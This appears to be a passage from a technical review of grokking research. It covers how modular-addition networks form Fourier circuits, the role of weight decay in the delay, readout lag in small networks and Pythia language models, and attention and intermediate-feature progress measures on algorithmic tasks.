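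Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, provide independent evidence for cleanup from 29 runs of a nearly identical transformer on addition modulo 97. They simplified one weight matrix at a time by keeping only its strongest directions, and counted how many directions were needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. Before the transition, the count was at least 27 to 53, depending on the matrix, and afterwards it was 8 to 13. A circuit with four or five key frequencies needs eight or ten directions, so this is roughly what one would expect once the memorised solution has gone.

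The phases differ between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes three stages, for a two-layer network without attention that adds modulo 23. In that network, the weight norm was still growing when the test loss dropped sharply. Weight decay became the dominant force only later, around step 10,000, and slowly removed the remaining errors. A fall in the weight norm is therefore not a general sign that grokking is coming.

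All of this evidence comes from watching training or from ablating networks afterwards. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) instead intervenes during training. On several algebraic tasks of this kind, it restricts the embedding at every step to components that cannot tell all the inputs apart. In addition modulo 12, for instance, a wave of frequency 6 separates only odd numbers from even ones. Networks restricted this way never grokked. Across 163 such restrictions, accuracy levelled off on average within 3% of a ceiling calculated from the missing information, while networks restricted to adequate components still grokked. The method gives researchers a principled way to build capability-blocked runs, but it would not work directly for addition modulo 113, because 113 is prime and every frequency except zero therefore gives each number its own angle.

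### Why the circuit replaces the memorised solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay causes a network to keep changing after it answers every training pair correctly. The training loss never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the network to score correct answers higher, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights down. They call a solution efficient if it produces high scores from small weights, and such a solution does better under both pressures. On their account, grokking requires a general solution that is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn. The network memorises first and later shifts its weights towards the general solution.

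Memorisation becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store each new example and so needs larger weights to reach the same scores. The Fourier circuit already gives the right answer for a new pair and needs no extra weight. The two solutions should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training set size. Varma and colleagues checked the premise by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data that they contained almost nothing but the Fourier circuit. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights for the same scores and the others did not.

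They also predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. The first, which they call ungrokking, is that a network that has grokked should lose the ability again if its training continues on a subset below the critical size. This happened. As the subset shrank, test accuracy fell sharply from near-perfect to near-zero, at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. The second is that, close to the critical size, the two solutions might settle into a mixture and leave the network partly accurate. In 200 runs on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them at 83% test accuracy. The first prediction is the stronger test, since the theory allowed for the second effect but did not require it.

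The account explains which solution the network ends up using, but Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit is slow to develop and why the delay grows so steeply as the data shrink. Nanda and colleagues' network did not grok within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% of the pairs (about 2,550). Some of Varma and colleagues' networks did generalise on fewer pairs, but took up to several million epochs.

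Two later papers link the timing to the size of the weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) treats the delay as the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights from the size needed for the memorised solution to the size needed for the general one. Because the weights shrink exponentially, the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests the idea by holding the weights at a fixed size during training, and finds that the delay grows exponentially with how far that size exceeds the size at which the network normally groks. Either result could help with forecasting, but the first paper's formula includes the weight size of the finished solution, which an observer would have to estimate in advance.

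Weight decay explains more of grokking in some networks than in others. When Nanda and colleagues turned it off, the network did not grok and excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form. But Mehendale and Chopra also trained a two-layer network without attention, using a squared-error loss, and it grokked at about step 12,700 with no weight decay and 13,400 with fairly strong weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge such cases and suggest that gradient descent itself also tends toward efficient solutions. This addition to their theory is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

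In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) briefly changed weight decay at different points on the plateau, then restored it, in 70 runs across three tasks, including modular addition. Early changes had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. Later in the plateau, while test accuracy was still at chance, larger temporary increases brought generalisation forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. Something in the network had therefore changed during the plateau, so that weight decay now influenced how soon it generalised. In the task they studied most closely, the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the plateau, so tracking the norm would not have revealed this change. Their method cannot give early warning either, because it compares when networks generalise, which is known only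 afterwards.

### Measures computed in hindsight

Restricted and excluded loss both require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read from the finished network. Without knowing them, an observer at epoch 1,400 would have had about 3.8 million possible sets of five to consider. Nanda and colleagues mention a partial solution, which is to compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value. This doesn't require the final frequencies, and it gave broadly similar curves. It still assumes that the network will use waves, which they knew only from taking apart a finished network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a similar objection to theories of training that start from a Fourier decomposition of the weights, and instead tries to derive the waves from the training data.

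Given that assumption, the frequencies may be identifiable very early in training. He and colleagues show that with small random starting weights, the frequencies within each neuron grow independently until one dominates. The dominant frequency is usually one that starts out strong and has nearly aligned input and output waves, so the starting weights largely determine which one it is. Their proof covers a simplified two-layer network, not a transformer.

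In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 97 and stopped when they had memorised 99% of the training pairs but had 0% accuracy on unseen pairs. From each neuron he took only the dominant frequency and the positions of its waves, then built a new network from ideal waves with those values. The rebuilt networks got 85% of unseen pairs right. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the result. At least in these networks, most of the algorithm, not just its frequencies, was already there at the end of memorisation.

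The same experiment shows that finding the algorithm early is not enough to forecast generalisation. Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the training labels replaced by random ones. These networks never generalised, finishing with 0.4% accuracy on unseen pairs, yet networks rebuilt from their final weights scored 96%. At the end of memorisation, the rebuilt score was 68% for these networks and 85% for those that later grokked, so a warning threshold of 60% would have flagged both.

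Mehendale and Chopra found the same problem with a measure of how periodic the neurons are, which requires neither the final frequencies nor any labels. The measure rose before grokking, but it also rose in every network that never grokked. Some of their comparison runs lasted a limited number of steps and might have grokked later. Others used randomly shuffled labels, so there was no rule to find.

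The delay before grokking also varies widely. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, every run memorised its training data within 250 steps, but grokking onset, defined as 95% test accuracy, came anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, restricted and excluded loss were both changing before the test loss dropped. But no one has established a level of either loss at which grokking becomes imminent, so an early change in them does not show when grokking will occur.

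### The clock and the pizza

A researcher who expects waves may still look for the wrong circuit. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. Both learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary transformer added angles as Nanda and colleagues' network does, an algorithm they call the clock. The other transformer had fixed attention weights, so it could not use attention to multiply, and it learned a different method, which they call the pizza.

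The pizza algorithm works with the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. Its coordinates are

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint identifies the sum. Since a midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, the network has to treat opposite directions as the same and double the angle. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. The score for an answer c is then approximately

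|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on the distance between the two inputs and makes the algorithm unreliable when they are on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums. In addition modulo 113 at frequency 14, the first factor is 0.63 for 50 and 80, but only 0.014 for two numbers that differ by 4, which are almost opposite at that frequency. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that some can distinguish sums that others can't.

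Zhong and colleagues distinguish the two with tests based on these formulas. One test measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. When they reduced the pizza network's embedding to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75%. As they increased the strength of attention from one design's level to the other's, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and about a tenth of the deeper ones, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles.

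The formulas imply that Nanda and colleagues' measures would misjudge a pizza network. Restricted loss keeps only terms that depend on a + b, which replaces the distance factor with its average over all pairs, about 0.64. Pairs that the network handles badly would therefore look as good as the others. Excluded loss would leave in the part of the pizza circuit's score that varies with distance, and so count that part as memorisation.

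Later work disputes whether these are two different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of circuits by treating all the neurons that share a representation as one object, and concluded that networks with fixed attention and networks with trainable attention implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders. Both papers may well be right at that level of description, but a progress measure built from particular terms in the output is still sensitive to lower-level differences.

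Researchers have already seen such failures. Swaroop's reconstruction relies on a rule relating the positions of a neuron's input and output waves. The rule holds only up to a half-turn in networks with a different activation function, tanh. These networks learned the task with 99.6% accuracy, but their reconstructions scored about 1%, no better than chance. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied restricted loss to modular subtraction, which looks almost the same as addition. The loss was close to zero for a finished addition network, as expected, but 0.71 for a finished subtraction network, because that network also depended on frequencies not counted as key.

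A measure can also transfer to a new task but give much less advance warning. Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss to a task in which a network decides whether two numbers have the same parity, meaning both are odd or both are even. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did, although the network typically took more than 9,000 epochs to generalise.

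## Features and readout in modular addition: which one is late

A network can have features that make the right answer easy to compute and still answer wrongly because its readout weights them incorrectly. Restricted and excluded loss cannot show whether the features or the readout developed late, so a researcher has to examine the features without the network's own readout.

### Fitting a new readout

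The readout scores each possible answer by multiplying every neuron's activity by a weight and adding the results. Suppose that, after memorisation, a few neurons respond weakly to the sum a + b while many others respond strongly to particular training pairs. The readout can get the training pairs right from the second group alone, so it may rely mostly on those neurons. On an unseen pair they contribute arbitrary scores and the network answers wrongly, although different readout weights would give the right answer from the same activity.

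The researcher looks for such weights by freezing a checkpoint's features, fitting a new readout to them on the training pairs alone, and testing it on the unseen pairs. If the new readout succeeds where the network fails, the features are ready and the network's own readout is late. A readout fitted to all the pairs would prove little, because it could memorise the test answers.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan run this test with ridge regression, which chooses the readout B that minimises

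Σ |B·h(x) − T(x)|² + τ|B|².

The sum runs over the training pairs x, and h(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer. T(x) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, shifted so that it averages zero, and τ sets the penalty on large weights. This penalty makes the fit rely mainly on strong features, because a weak one needs large weights to have any effect. The refitted readout is never put into the network, so it does not affect training.

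### The Fourier fraction

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan pair the refit with the Fourier fraction, which measures how much the features already depend on the sum a + b. For each neuron, they take its activity on all p² pairs, subtract the mean, and average the result over the p pairs that share each sum. This leaves only the part of the response that depends on a + b. The Fourier fraction is the energy of this part divided by the total energy, where energy is the sum of squares over all pairs and neurons. It is 1 if every neuron responds only to the sum, and 0 if no neuron's average response changes with the sum.

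Computing the fraction requires knowing that the task is addition, but not which frequencies the finished network will use. It can therefore be computed during training, unlike restricted loss.

A high value is not necessary for good performance. Take a neuron that squares the sum of two waves:

(cos wa + cos wb)² = 1 + ½cos 2wa + ½cos 2wb + cos w(a+b) + cos w(a−b).

A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the four waves contribute energy in the ratio ¼ : ¼ : 1 : 1. Only the third wave depends on a + b, so the Fourier fraction is 1/2.5, or 0.4. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan give the same figure for an ideal network of squaring neurons, one that separates right answers from wrong ones by the widest possible margin.

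Knowing the task's structure can greatly change when a measure first moves. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained 60 transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so listing the answers by exponent turns multiplication into addition. Sivasankar measured how many neurons shared the same strongest frequency with the answers in this order, in numerical order and in random order. The neurons' activity was identical each time, but in all 60 networks the measure crossed its threshold first in the exponent order. In the other orders it often crossed only after the network had generalised. A flat curve may therefore mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong description of the task.

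### Learning while the loss stays level

In their main experiment, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31, using 768 of the 961 input pairs. They used a simplified version of the Muon optimiser, whose steps do not shrink as the gradient does. They chose a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000 based on development runs, and fixed it before drawing the starting weights and training pairs for 20 new runs.

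| | Update 4,500 | Update 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on unseen pairs | 0% | 91.7–98.4% |
| Fourier fraction | 0.018–0.020 | 0.115–0.116 |

Within the window, the highest training loss in each run was only 6.3–7.8% above the lowest. The refitted readout reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs at update 6,500 in every run. The network itself reached that accuracy between updates 9,631 and 11,665, more than 3,000 updates later.

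The training loss stayed near 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the right answer. With 31 possible answers, 22% can easily be the highest probability, so a network can classify every training pair correctly at this loss. When the loss is flat, the network's average confidence on those pairs has stopped changing, but its features and its answers to unseen pairs can still change.

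Most of the rise in the Fourier fraction came from the disappearance of unrelated activity as the hidden weights shrank to less than half their size. During the window, the energy that depends on a + b grew by only 22–31%, while the total energy fell to about a fifth of its starting value. The refit's early success is also partly ambiguous, because its penalty has a different effect when all the features shrink. The experiment shows that this fitting rule could extract the answers early, but not how much of that was due to better features and how much to smaller ones.

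The loss fell by 1.5–3.4% while the network's accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 10% to 90%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan then tested whether a network could generalise without this fall. They used addition modulo 23 and decided in advance that at least 18 of 20 runs had to pass, but only 10 did. They repeated the test with new runs, requiring no fall only until accuracy reached 50%, and all 20 passed.

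A first search of 96 runs, at modulus 17, found no settings that behaved this way, and the settings for the main experiment came from a second search of 48 runs. With further tuning, 117 of 120 networks with three to five hidden layers met a similar criterion at modulus 31, but the same settings failed at modulus 23. The results show that a network can generalise while its training loss stays level, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

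### What the two theorems assume

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that such runs exist for networks with one hidden layer and the same kind of update. Their first theorem holds for every prime p ≥ 101. The training set consists of the pairs whose difference is a nonzero square modulo p, which is just under half the table. Throughout the run, the network gets every training pair right, and its loss stays within 0.0201 of the loss it would have if it assigned equal probability to every answer. Meanwhile, the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998, and accuracy on unseen pairs goes from 0 to 100%.

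In the proof, one group of neurons gives correct answers by a small margin from the start. A second group is active only on unseen pairs, where it initially pushes the output toward wrong answers. The network generalises once weight decay has shrunk the second group enough for the first to determine the answer. The theorem doesn't establish whether a refitted readout would succeed before the network does.

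In the second theorem, the refit does come first. Each pair enters the training set at random with probability 4/5, and the loss stays within 5% of a chosen positive level, which can be arbitrarily low. The refitted readout is accurate from the first update, but the network becomes accurate only at the end of the window. This holds for sufficiently large primes p, with probability at least 1 − 2/√p over the choice of training set. However, the features at the start can already express any function of the two inputs. They gain no new information, and only the refit's choice among the possible readouts improves.

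Both theorems start from specially constructed weights, and in the second theorem these are built from the training data. Neither theorem shows that training from ordinary random weights reaches such a state. The networks are also very large. The second theorem needs p²(p−1)² neurons, or about 102 million for p = 101.

### Two speeds of learning

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) separates features from readout on a wider range of tasks: addition modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and sparse parity. In this split, which the paper calls a representation-readout decomposition, every layer before the last is part of an encoder that produces the features, and the last layer is the readout.

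Their main measure of the features is the critical dimension. They project the features at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions, and find the smallest number at which a flat boundary can still separate the examples of different answers at least half the time. A low critical dimension means that many different readouts would work. The measure needs the labels but no knowledge of the algorithm, so unlike the Fourier fraction it applies to any classification task.

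Chou and colleagues found that the critical dimension fell gradually, which counts against the view that features barely change until grokking begins and then reorganise quickly. On that view, the critical dimension should have stayed level and then dropped. Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 20–80% of its total fall on training examples, and 5–50% of its fall on unseen examples, came before accuracy on unseen examples began to rise. In some cases, therefore, almost all the improvement relevant to new examples came during or after the transition.

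They also conclude that, before grokking, the readout learns in a direction that favours the training examples. Their evidence is a score for how closely similarities between features match similarities between labels. During the plateau, the score was higher for training examples than for unseen ones, and this difference was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok. But the score is calculated from features and labels, not the readout's weights. It therefore shows that the features themselves grouped the training examples better, so at least part of the bias towards those examples was in the encoder.

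#### Late generalisation caused by the training recipe

The same measures can also show when nothing useful is developing during the delay before test accuracy rises. Chou and colleagues re-examined a reported case of grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The original experiment multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Final test accuracy was only about 80%, although a support vector machine, a standard older method, gets close to 98% on the task. During the plateau, the critical dimension rose and a newly fitted linear readout became less accurate, so the features were getting worse. The delay disappeared with ordinary starting weights and the full data.

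They drew a similar conclusion about a case of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. The researchers had replaced some training labels with wrong ones. The features deteriorated while test accuracy fell, and later updates to the network mainly fitted the wrong labels. Without the wrong labels, the double descent disappeared.

The delay in the MNIST case goes away under normal training, which is weak evidence that it is an artefact, because networks trained on modular addition also stop grokking when they have plenty of data. It is more informative that the features improve during the delay in modular addition but got worse in the MNIST case.

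### Weight decay and the length of the gap

If generalisation has to wait for the memorised solution to shrink, as *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* proposes, weight decay should set the length of the wait. Each training step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. If nothing else acts on the memorised part, the time it takes to shrink from size M to size m is

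t = ln(M/m) / (ηλ),

so doubling the weight decay halves the wait. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, where ηλ is 0.001, shrinking to a tenth takes about 2,300 steps.

The first version of Sivasankar's *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* (2026) reported that, in nine modular-addition runs, neurons reached a high level of agreement on one frequency 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. When training was restarted from that point with different strengths of weight decay, λ, the remaining time to grokking was proportional to 1/λ. Sivasankar called this agreement causal and the earliest available predictor of grokking.

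The revised version withdraws both claims and no longer relies on the law. The intervention changed weight decay, not the agreement between neurons, so it could not show that the agreement caused anything. The agreement's early timing was also weak evidence, because anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking, whether or not it is related to the circuit. In all 179 new runs that grokked, the network memorised its training set first, and in every task memorisation preceded grokking by a wider average margin than the precursor did.

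Other work supports the law, at least in small transformers. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 53, with 12 runs per weight decay setting, and found that the delay scaled as the weight decay λ to the power −1.02. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derived the same scaling and checked the exponential decay behind it in individual runs. In 39 good fits, the decay was close to exponential, as predicted, but about four times slower than the theory gives for plain gradient descent, so its rate still has to be measured.

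The relationship is weaker when more of the set-up varies. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted 297 runs that differed in several settings at once and found an exponent of −0.64, so doubling weight decay shortens the time to generalise by about 36% instead of 50%. Doubling the share of the table used for training had a much stronger effect, shortening the time by about three quarters.

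The law also does not show which part of the network is late. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir) proves for a broad class of losses that training with small weight decay λ first settles on a solution and then, after a time of order 1/λ, drifts slowly towards smaller weights. Features play no part in the proof. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) finds late generalisation at a rate set by weight decay in a model with fixed features, where only the readout can be late. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) finds the same scaling when features change, and concludes that both kinds of model share it.

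### Readout lag in language models

The readout can also be late in language models, though for a different reason. A language model's readout has one list of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the model has to learn all of them during pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. If h is the final internal activity and w the weights for one token, that token's score is h·w. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

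Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

The outputs show only this total, not how much of it came from the features (Δh) and how much from the readout (Δw).

*Learning to Read Out* follows the readout through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. In models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights, the readout reorganised most between about steps 500 and 1,600 (0.4–1.1% of training). In the smallest model, broad word categories such as animals were recognisable in the readout's weights by step 1,000. In a fourth model, OLMo-2-7B, the reorganisation also peaked early, at 1–3% of training, but the peak was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

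At that stage the features were ahead of the readout. In one test, the model had to choose the verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular. By step 512, a linear probe on the largest Pythia model's features could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was at chance. Even the best readout taken from another intermediate checkpoint was at chance. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens or on random features stayed near chance, so training a classifier does not by itself explain the first probe's success.

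Taking the readout from a later checkpoint did help with predicting ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, combining the 1-billion-weight model's step-256 features with its step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 1.50, which makes the correct next token about 4.5 times as probable on average. With step-512 features, the same readout lowered the loss by only 0.15, so the readout's lag behind the features was already shrinking.

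Causal evidence comes from training three 31-million-weight models that had the same starting weights and data and differed only in how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned faster, its weights developed sooner and the outputs caught up with the features sooner. After about 3% of the training data, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 2.08 lower than the one with the slowest. By the end, all three losses were within 0.06 of each other. Each setting was run only once. The readout also held about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

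Those models' outputs differed greatly early in training, but the difference was almost no help in predicting where training would end. Early outputs can also make an ability seem absent when the features already support it. A probe can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that a model will produce an answer it cannot yet give. *Learning to Read Out* therefore recommends reporting output accuracy, probe accuracy and the accuracy of borrowed readouts together. The problem mainly affects early checkpoints. Later in training, each checkpoint's features worked best with its own readout or a neighbouring one.

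### What changes in the three-phase account

Nanda and colleagues based their account of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup on a transformer, where a late readout does not seem to explain the delay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a transformer with nearly the same layout on addition modulo 113, using their own update rule. In all 10 runs, the refitted readout reached 50% accuracy later than the network did, by a median of 1,200 updates. The refitted readout gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies, but the transformer's features contained only 7 to 13 of them at that point.

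Keeping only the eight strongest frequencies, chosen from the training pairs, moved the refitted readout ahead of the network by a median of 700 updates. But filtering the network's own output to the same eight frequencies put it ahead of the unfiltered output by about as much. So the transformer's readout was already using the right features roughly as well as a new readout could, and memorised terms in the output were hiding the result. This supports Nanda and colleagues' explanation of the sudden jump as cleanup.

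In the networks with one hidden layer, circuit formation covers two events that can be thousands of updates apart. The features first become good enough for a new readout to use, and the network's own answers improve later. Some cleanup also happens early, since unrelated activity was already shrinking while the features were becoming usable. A measure of the circuit alone therefore leaves out much of what determines the timing. Across nine tasks, Sivasankar found a rank correlation of only 0.18 between the step when neurons came to agree and the step when the network grokked. Sivasankar suggests that a forecast would also have to track the decline of the memorised solution, and that researchers should judge the forecast by its error on new runs.

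## Other algorithmic tasks: attention patterns and intermediate results learned early

In modular addition, a memorised solution hides the circuit, and much of the delay is the time the network takes to lose the memorised solution. Two studies of other tasks ruled out this explanation by training on fresh examples throughout, as Barak and colleagues did for sparse parity. Both still found long plateaus during which part of the correct computation was already forming.

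### Attention on the right positions

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on a task they call the moving-window sum. The network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator, and has to write 16 numbers in return. The first output copies the first input. Each later output adds the input at the same place to the one before it, modulo 17:

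y₁ = x₁, and yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17 for i ≥ 2.

With only four numbers, the input 3, 5, 16, 4 would give 3, 8, 4, 3.

The main network has one layer with a single attention head, which has to bring the right two inputs to each output position before the later layers can add them. Since the task determines which inputs these are, Gopalani and Hu could define an attention progress measure:

APM = (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over the pairs in Ω) / (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs).

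Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and Ω is the set of pairs that the answers depend on. The measure is the share of attention on the right positions. Suppose an output position can attend to 20 tokens and its answer depends on two of them. If it spreads its attention evenly, each token gets a weight of 0.05 and the measure is 0.1. If the two relevant tokens get 0.3 each, the measure is 0.6. In the actual task, an output position can attend to between 17 and 32 tokens, so even attention would give a measure of about 0.08.

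The formula uses absolute values because attention weights in this network can be negative. The network uses linear attention, which omits softmax, the step that normally makes the weights positive and sum to one. Earlier work had attributed plateaus to softmax, so Gopalani and Hu removed it to rule out that cause. The plateau still occurred, and it lasted longer when they used softmax.

The network trained on a new batch of 256 sequences at every step. Between about steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell while the attention measure rose noticeably. Over the whole run, the measure climbed steadily from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than the loss or the accuracy changed. It therefore meets the conditions on timing and smoothness.

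During the plateau, the network soon copied the first number correctly, but elsewhere it tended to repeat the same token. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens matched the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers. Its activations at different output positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. This similarity arose in the attention layer and was absent from the activations going into it. A plausible explanation is that an untrained attention head delivers much the same mixture to every position, so later layers have little information with which to produce different outputs. Both the repetition and the similarity declined as attention moved to the correct positions.

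### Changing the attention during training

To test whether slow attention learning causes the plateau, Gopalani and Hu changed the attention while the network was training. From a chosen step onwards, they multiplied the weights on the needed positions by a constant c. If those positions had a share s of the attention, their new share is

cs / (cs + 1 − s),

so c = 10 turns a share of 0.1 into 0.53, and c = 0.2 turns it into 0.02.

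With c = 10 from the first step, the network learned faster, and the similarity between positions peaked briefly at about 0.6. Switching to c = 10 at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. With c = 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer and the repeated outputs continued throughout.

In a second test, the researchers froze the embeddings and attention weights from a finished network and trained the other layers from random starting weights. The loss no longer had a plateau. The plateau also disappeared when they took only the attention weights that determine which positions the head attends to, without those that determine what information it passes on. Starting with trained MLP layers, which process each position separately, did not remove the plateau, and neither did starting with a trained embedding and readout. The attention weights must therefore have been essential to the improvement when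 they were transferred with the embeddings.

This is more direct causal evidence than researchers have for restricted loss or weight movement, because the intervention changes the quantity that the measure tracks and the end of the plateau moves in the expected direction. However, in linear attention, multiplying the right weights also enlarges the signal from those positions, so the share of attention may not account for the whole effect. The test with trained attention weights does not have this problem. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn and do not identify a level of the measure at which the loss is about to fall.

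In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues applied a similar intervention to two other tasks. In one, the network reads 16 random bits and writes 16 more, each the parity of three of the input bits, which is like solving 16 sparse parity problems at once. With a bonus added to the attention on the right bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In the other task, the network predicts rows of coloured cells, each of which depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. Without the bonus, the plateau grew with the length of the row, and no network made progress within 10,000 steps on rows of 512 cells. Adding the bonus shortened the plateau to about 100 steps at every length.

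The parity experiment also shows that attention can cause a plateau without giving much warning of its end. The loss fell in a series of jumps, each corresponding to one of the output bits. Before the jump that Baherwani and colleagues examined most closely, two heads spread their attention almost evenly. The heads narrowed their attention to the right bits as the loss fell. The researchers tracked how concentrated the attention was, so a measure of how much of it fell on the right bits might have moved sooner. They also found that attention patterns hold back some abilities in pretrained language models.

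In another small transformer, the warning came much earlier. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, used a lookup task in which each string has several possible answers and a short code indicates the right one. The network first ignored the code and gave all the possible answers equal probability, so the loss stayed flat. Sahasrabudhe tested when the network started using the codes by swapping them between examples and checking whether the loss rose. Swapping began to raise the loss about halfway through the plateau, as an attention head that carries the codes' information formed. However, most settings had only one run, and the network trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, so memorisation can't be ruled out.

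### Intermediate results in standard algorithms

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the intermediate results that a person would write down when working through a problem, rather than for attention patterns. They chose ten tasks with well-known algorithms: adding and multiplying binary numbers, taking a majority vote among majority votes, finding the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum, scheduling as many non-overlapping activities as possible, and five problems on graphs. They trained 18,544 transformers, between 1,316 and 3,565 per task, and no network saw any example twice.

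For each amount of computing power, they kept the network with the lowest loss. On six of the tasks, this loss changed little over a wide range of computing power and then fell quickly. Before the quick fall, it was roughly constant on four of these tasks and declined slowly on multiplication and breadth-first search (visiting the points of a graph in order of distance from a starting point). Single training runs also had a slow phase followed by a fast one.

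Binary addition shows why a correct intermediate result may not lower the loss. The network reads and writes numbers from the lowest bit upwards, so 6 + 7 = 13 becomes 0110 + 1110 = 10110. Each output bit is the parity of three bits: one from each number and the carry from the previous place. As in sparse parity, having only some of these bits may barely help. A network that has the carry but lacks one of the input bits is right half the time, no better than guessing.

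Having both input bits without the carry helps only in the lowest places. No carry enters the first place. If p is the chance of a carry into one place, the chance of a carry into the next is ¼ + p/2, because two 1s always produce a carry and a single 1 produces one only if another carry came in. The chance is therefore ¼ for the second place, ⅜ for the third and 7/16 for the fourth, and it approaches ½ in higher places. A network that always leaves out the carry is right 75% of the time in the second place, 62.5% in the third and about 56% in the fourth. This fits Naidu and colleagues' suggestion that the loss stays level because the network needs several results at once.

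To look for the intermediate results, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes on 10,000 examples that the network had not seen. They trained a separate probe for every layer and token position, kept the best-fitting probe at each position, and tested it on 1,000 new examples. They repeated this on untrained networks for comparison, because a probe can often extract simple properties of the input even from a network with random weights.

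They call an intermediate result a quiet feature if a probe can find it before the loss drops, and a loud feature if it appears during or after the drop. The carry was a quiet feature in both addition and multiplication, as was the queue of points waiting to be visited in breadth-first search. In the largest-sum task, the quiet feature was whether the previous number was negative. The largest sum of any stretch ending at the current number, which is the main quantity in the standard algorithm for that task, was a loud feature. The features that form early can therefore be the simple ones, with the most informative part appearing only as the loss falls.

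Even a single feature forms gradually. In the addition task, the probes detected the carry first at the low-order positions, where it depends on the fewest input bits. In the breadth-first search task, they detected the queue first at the later positions.

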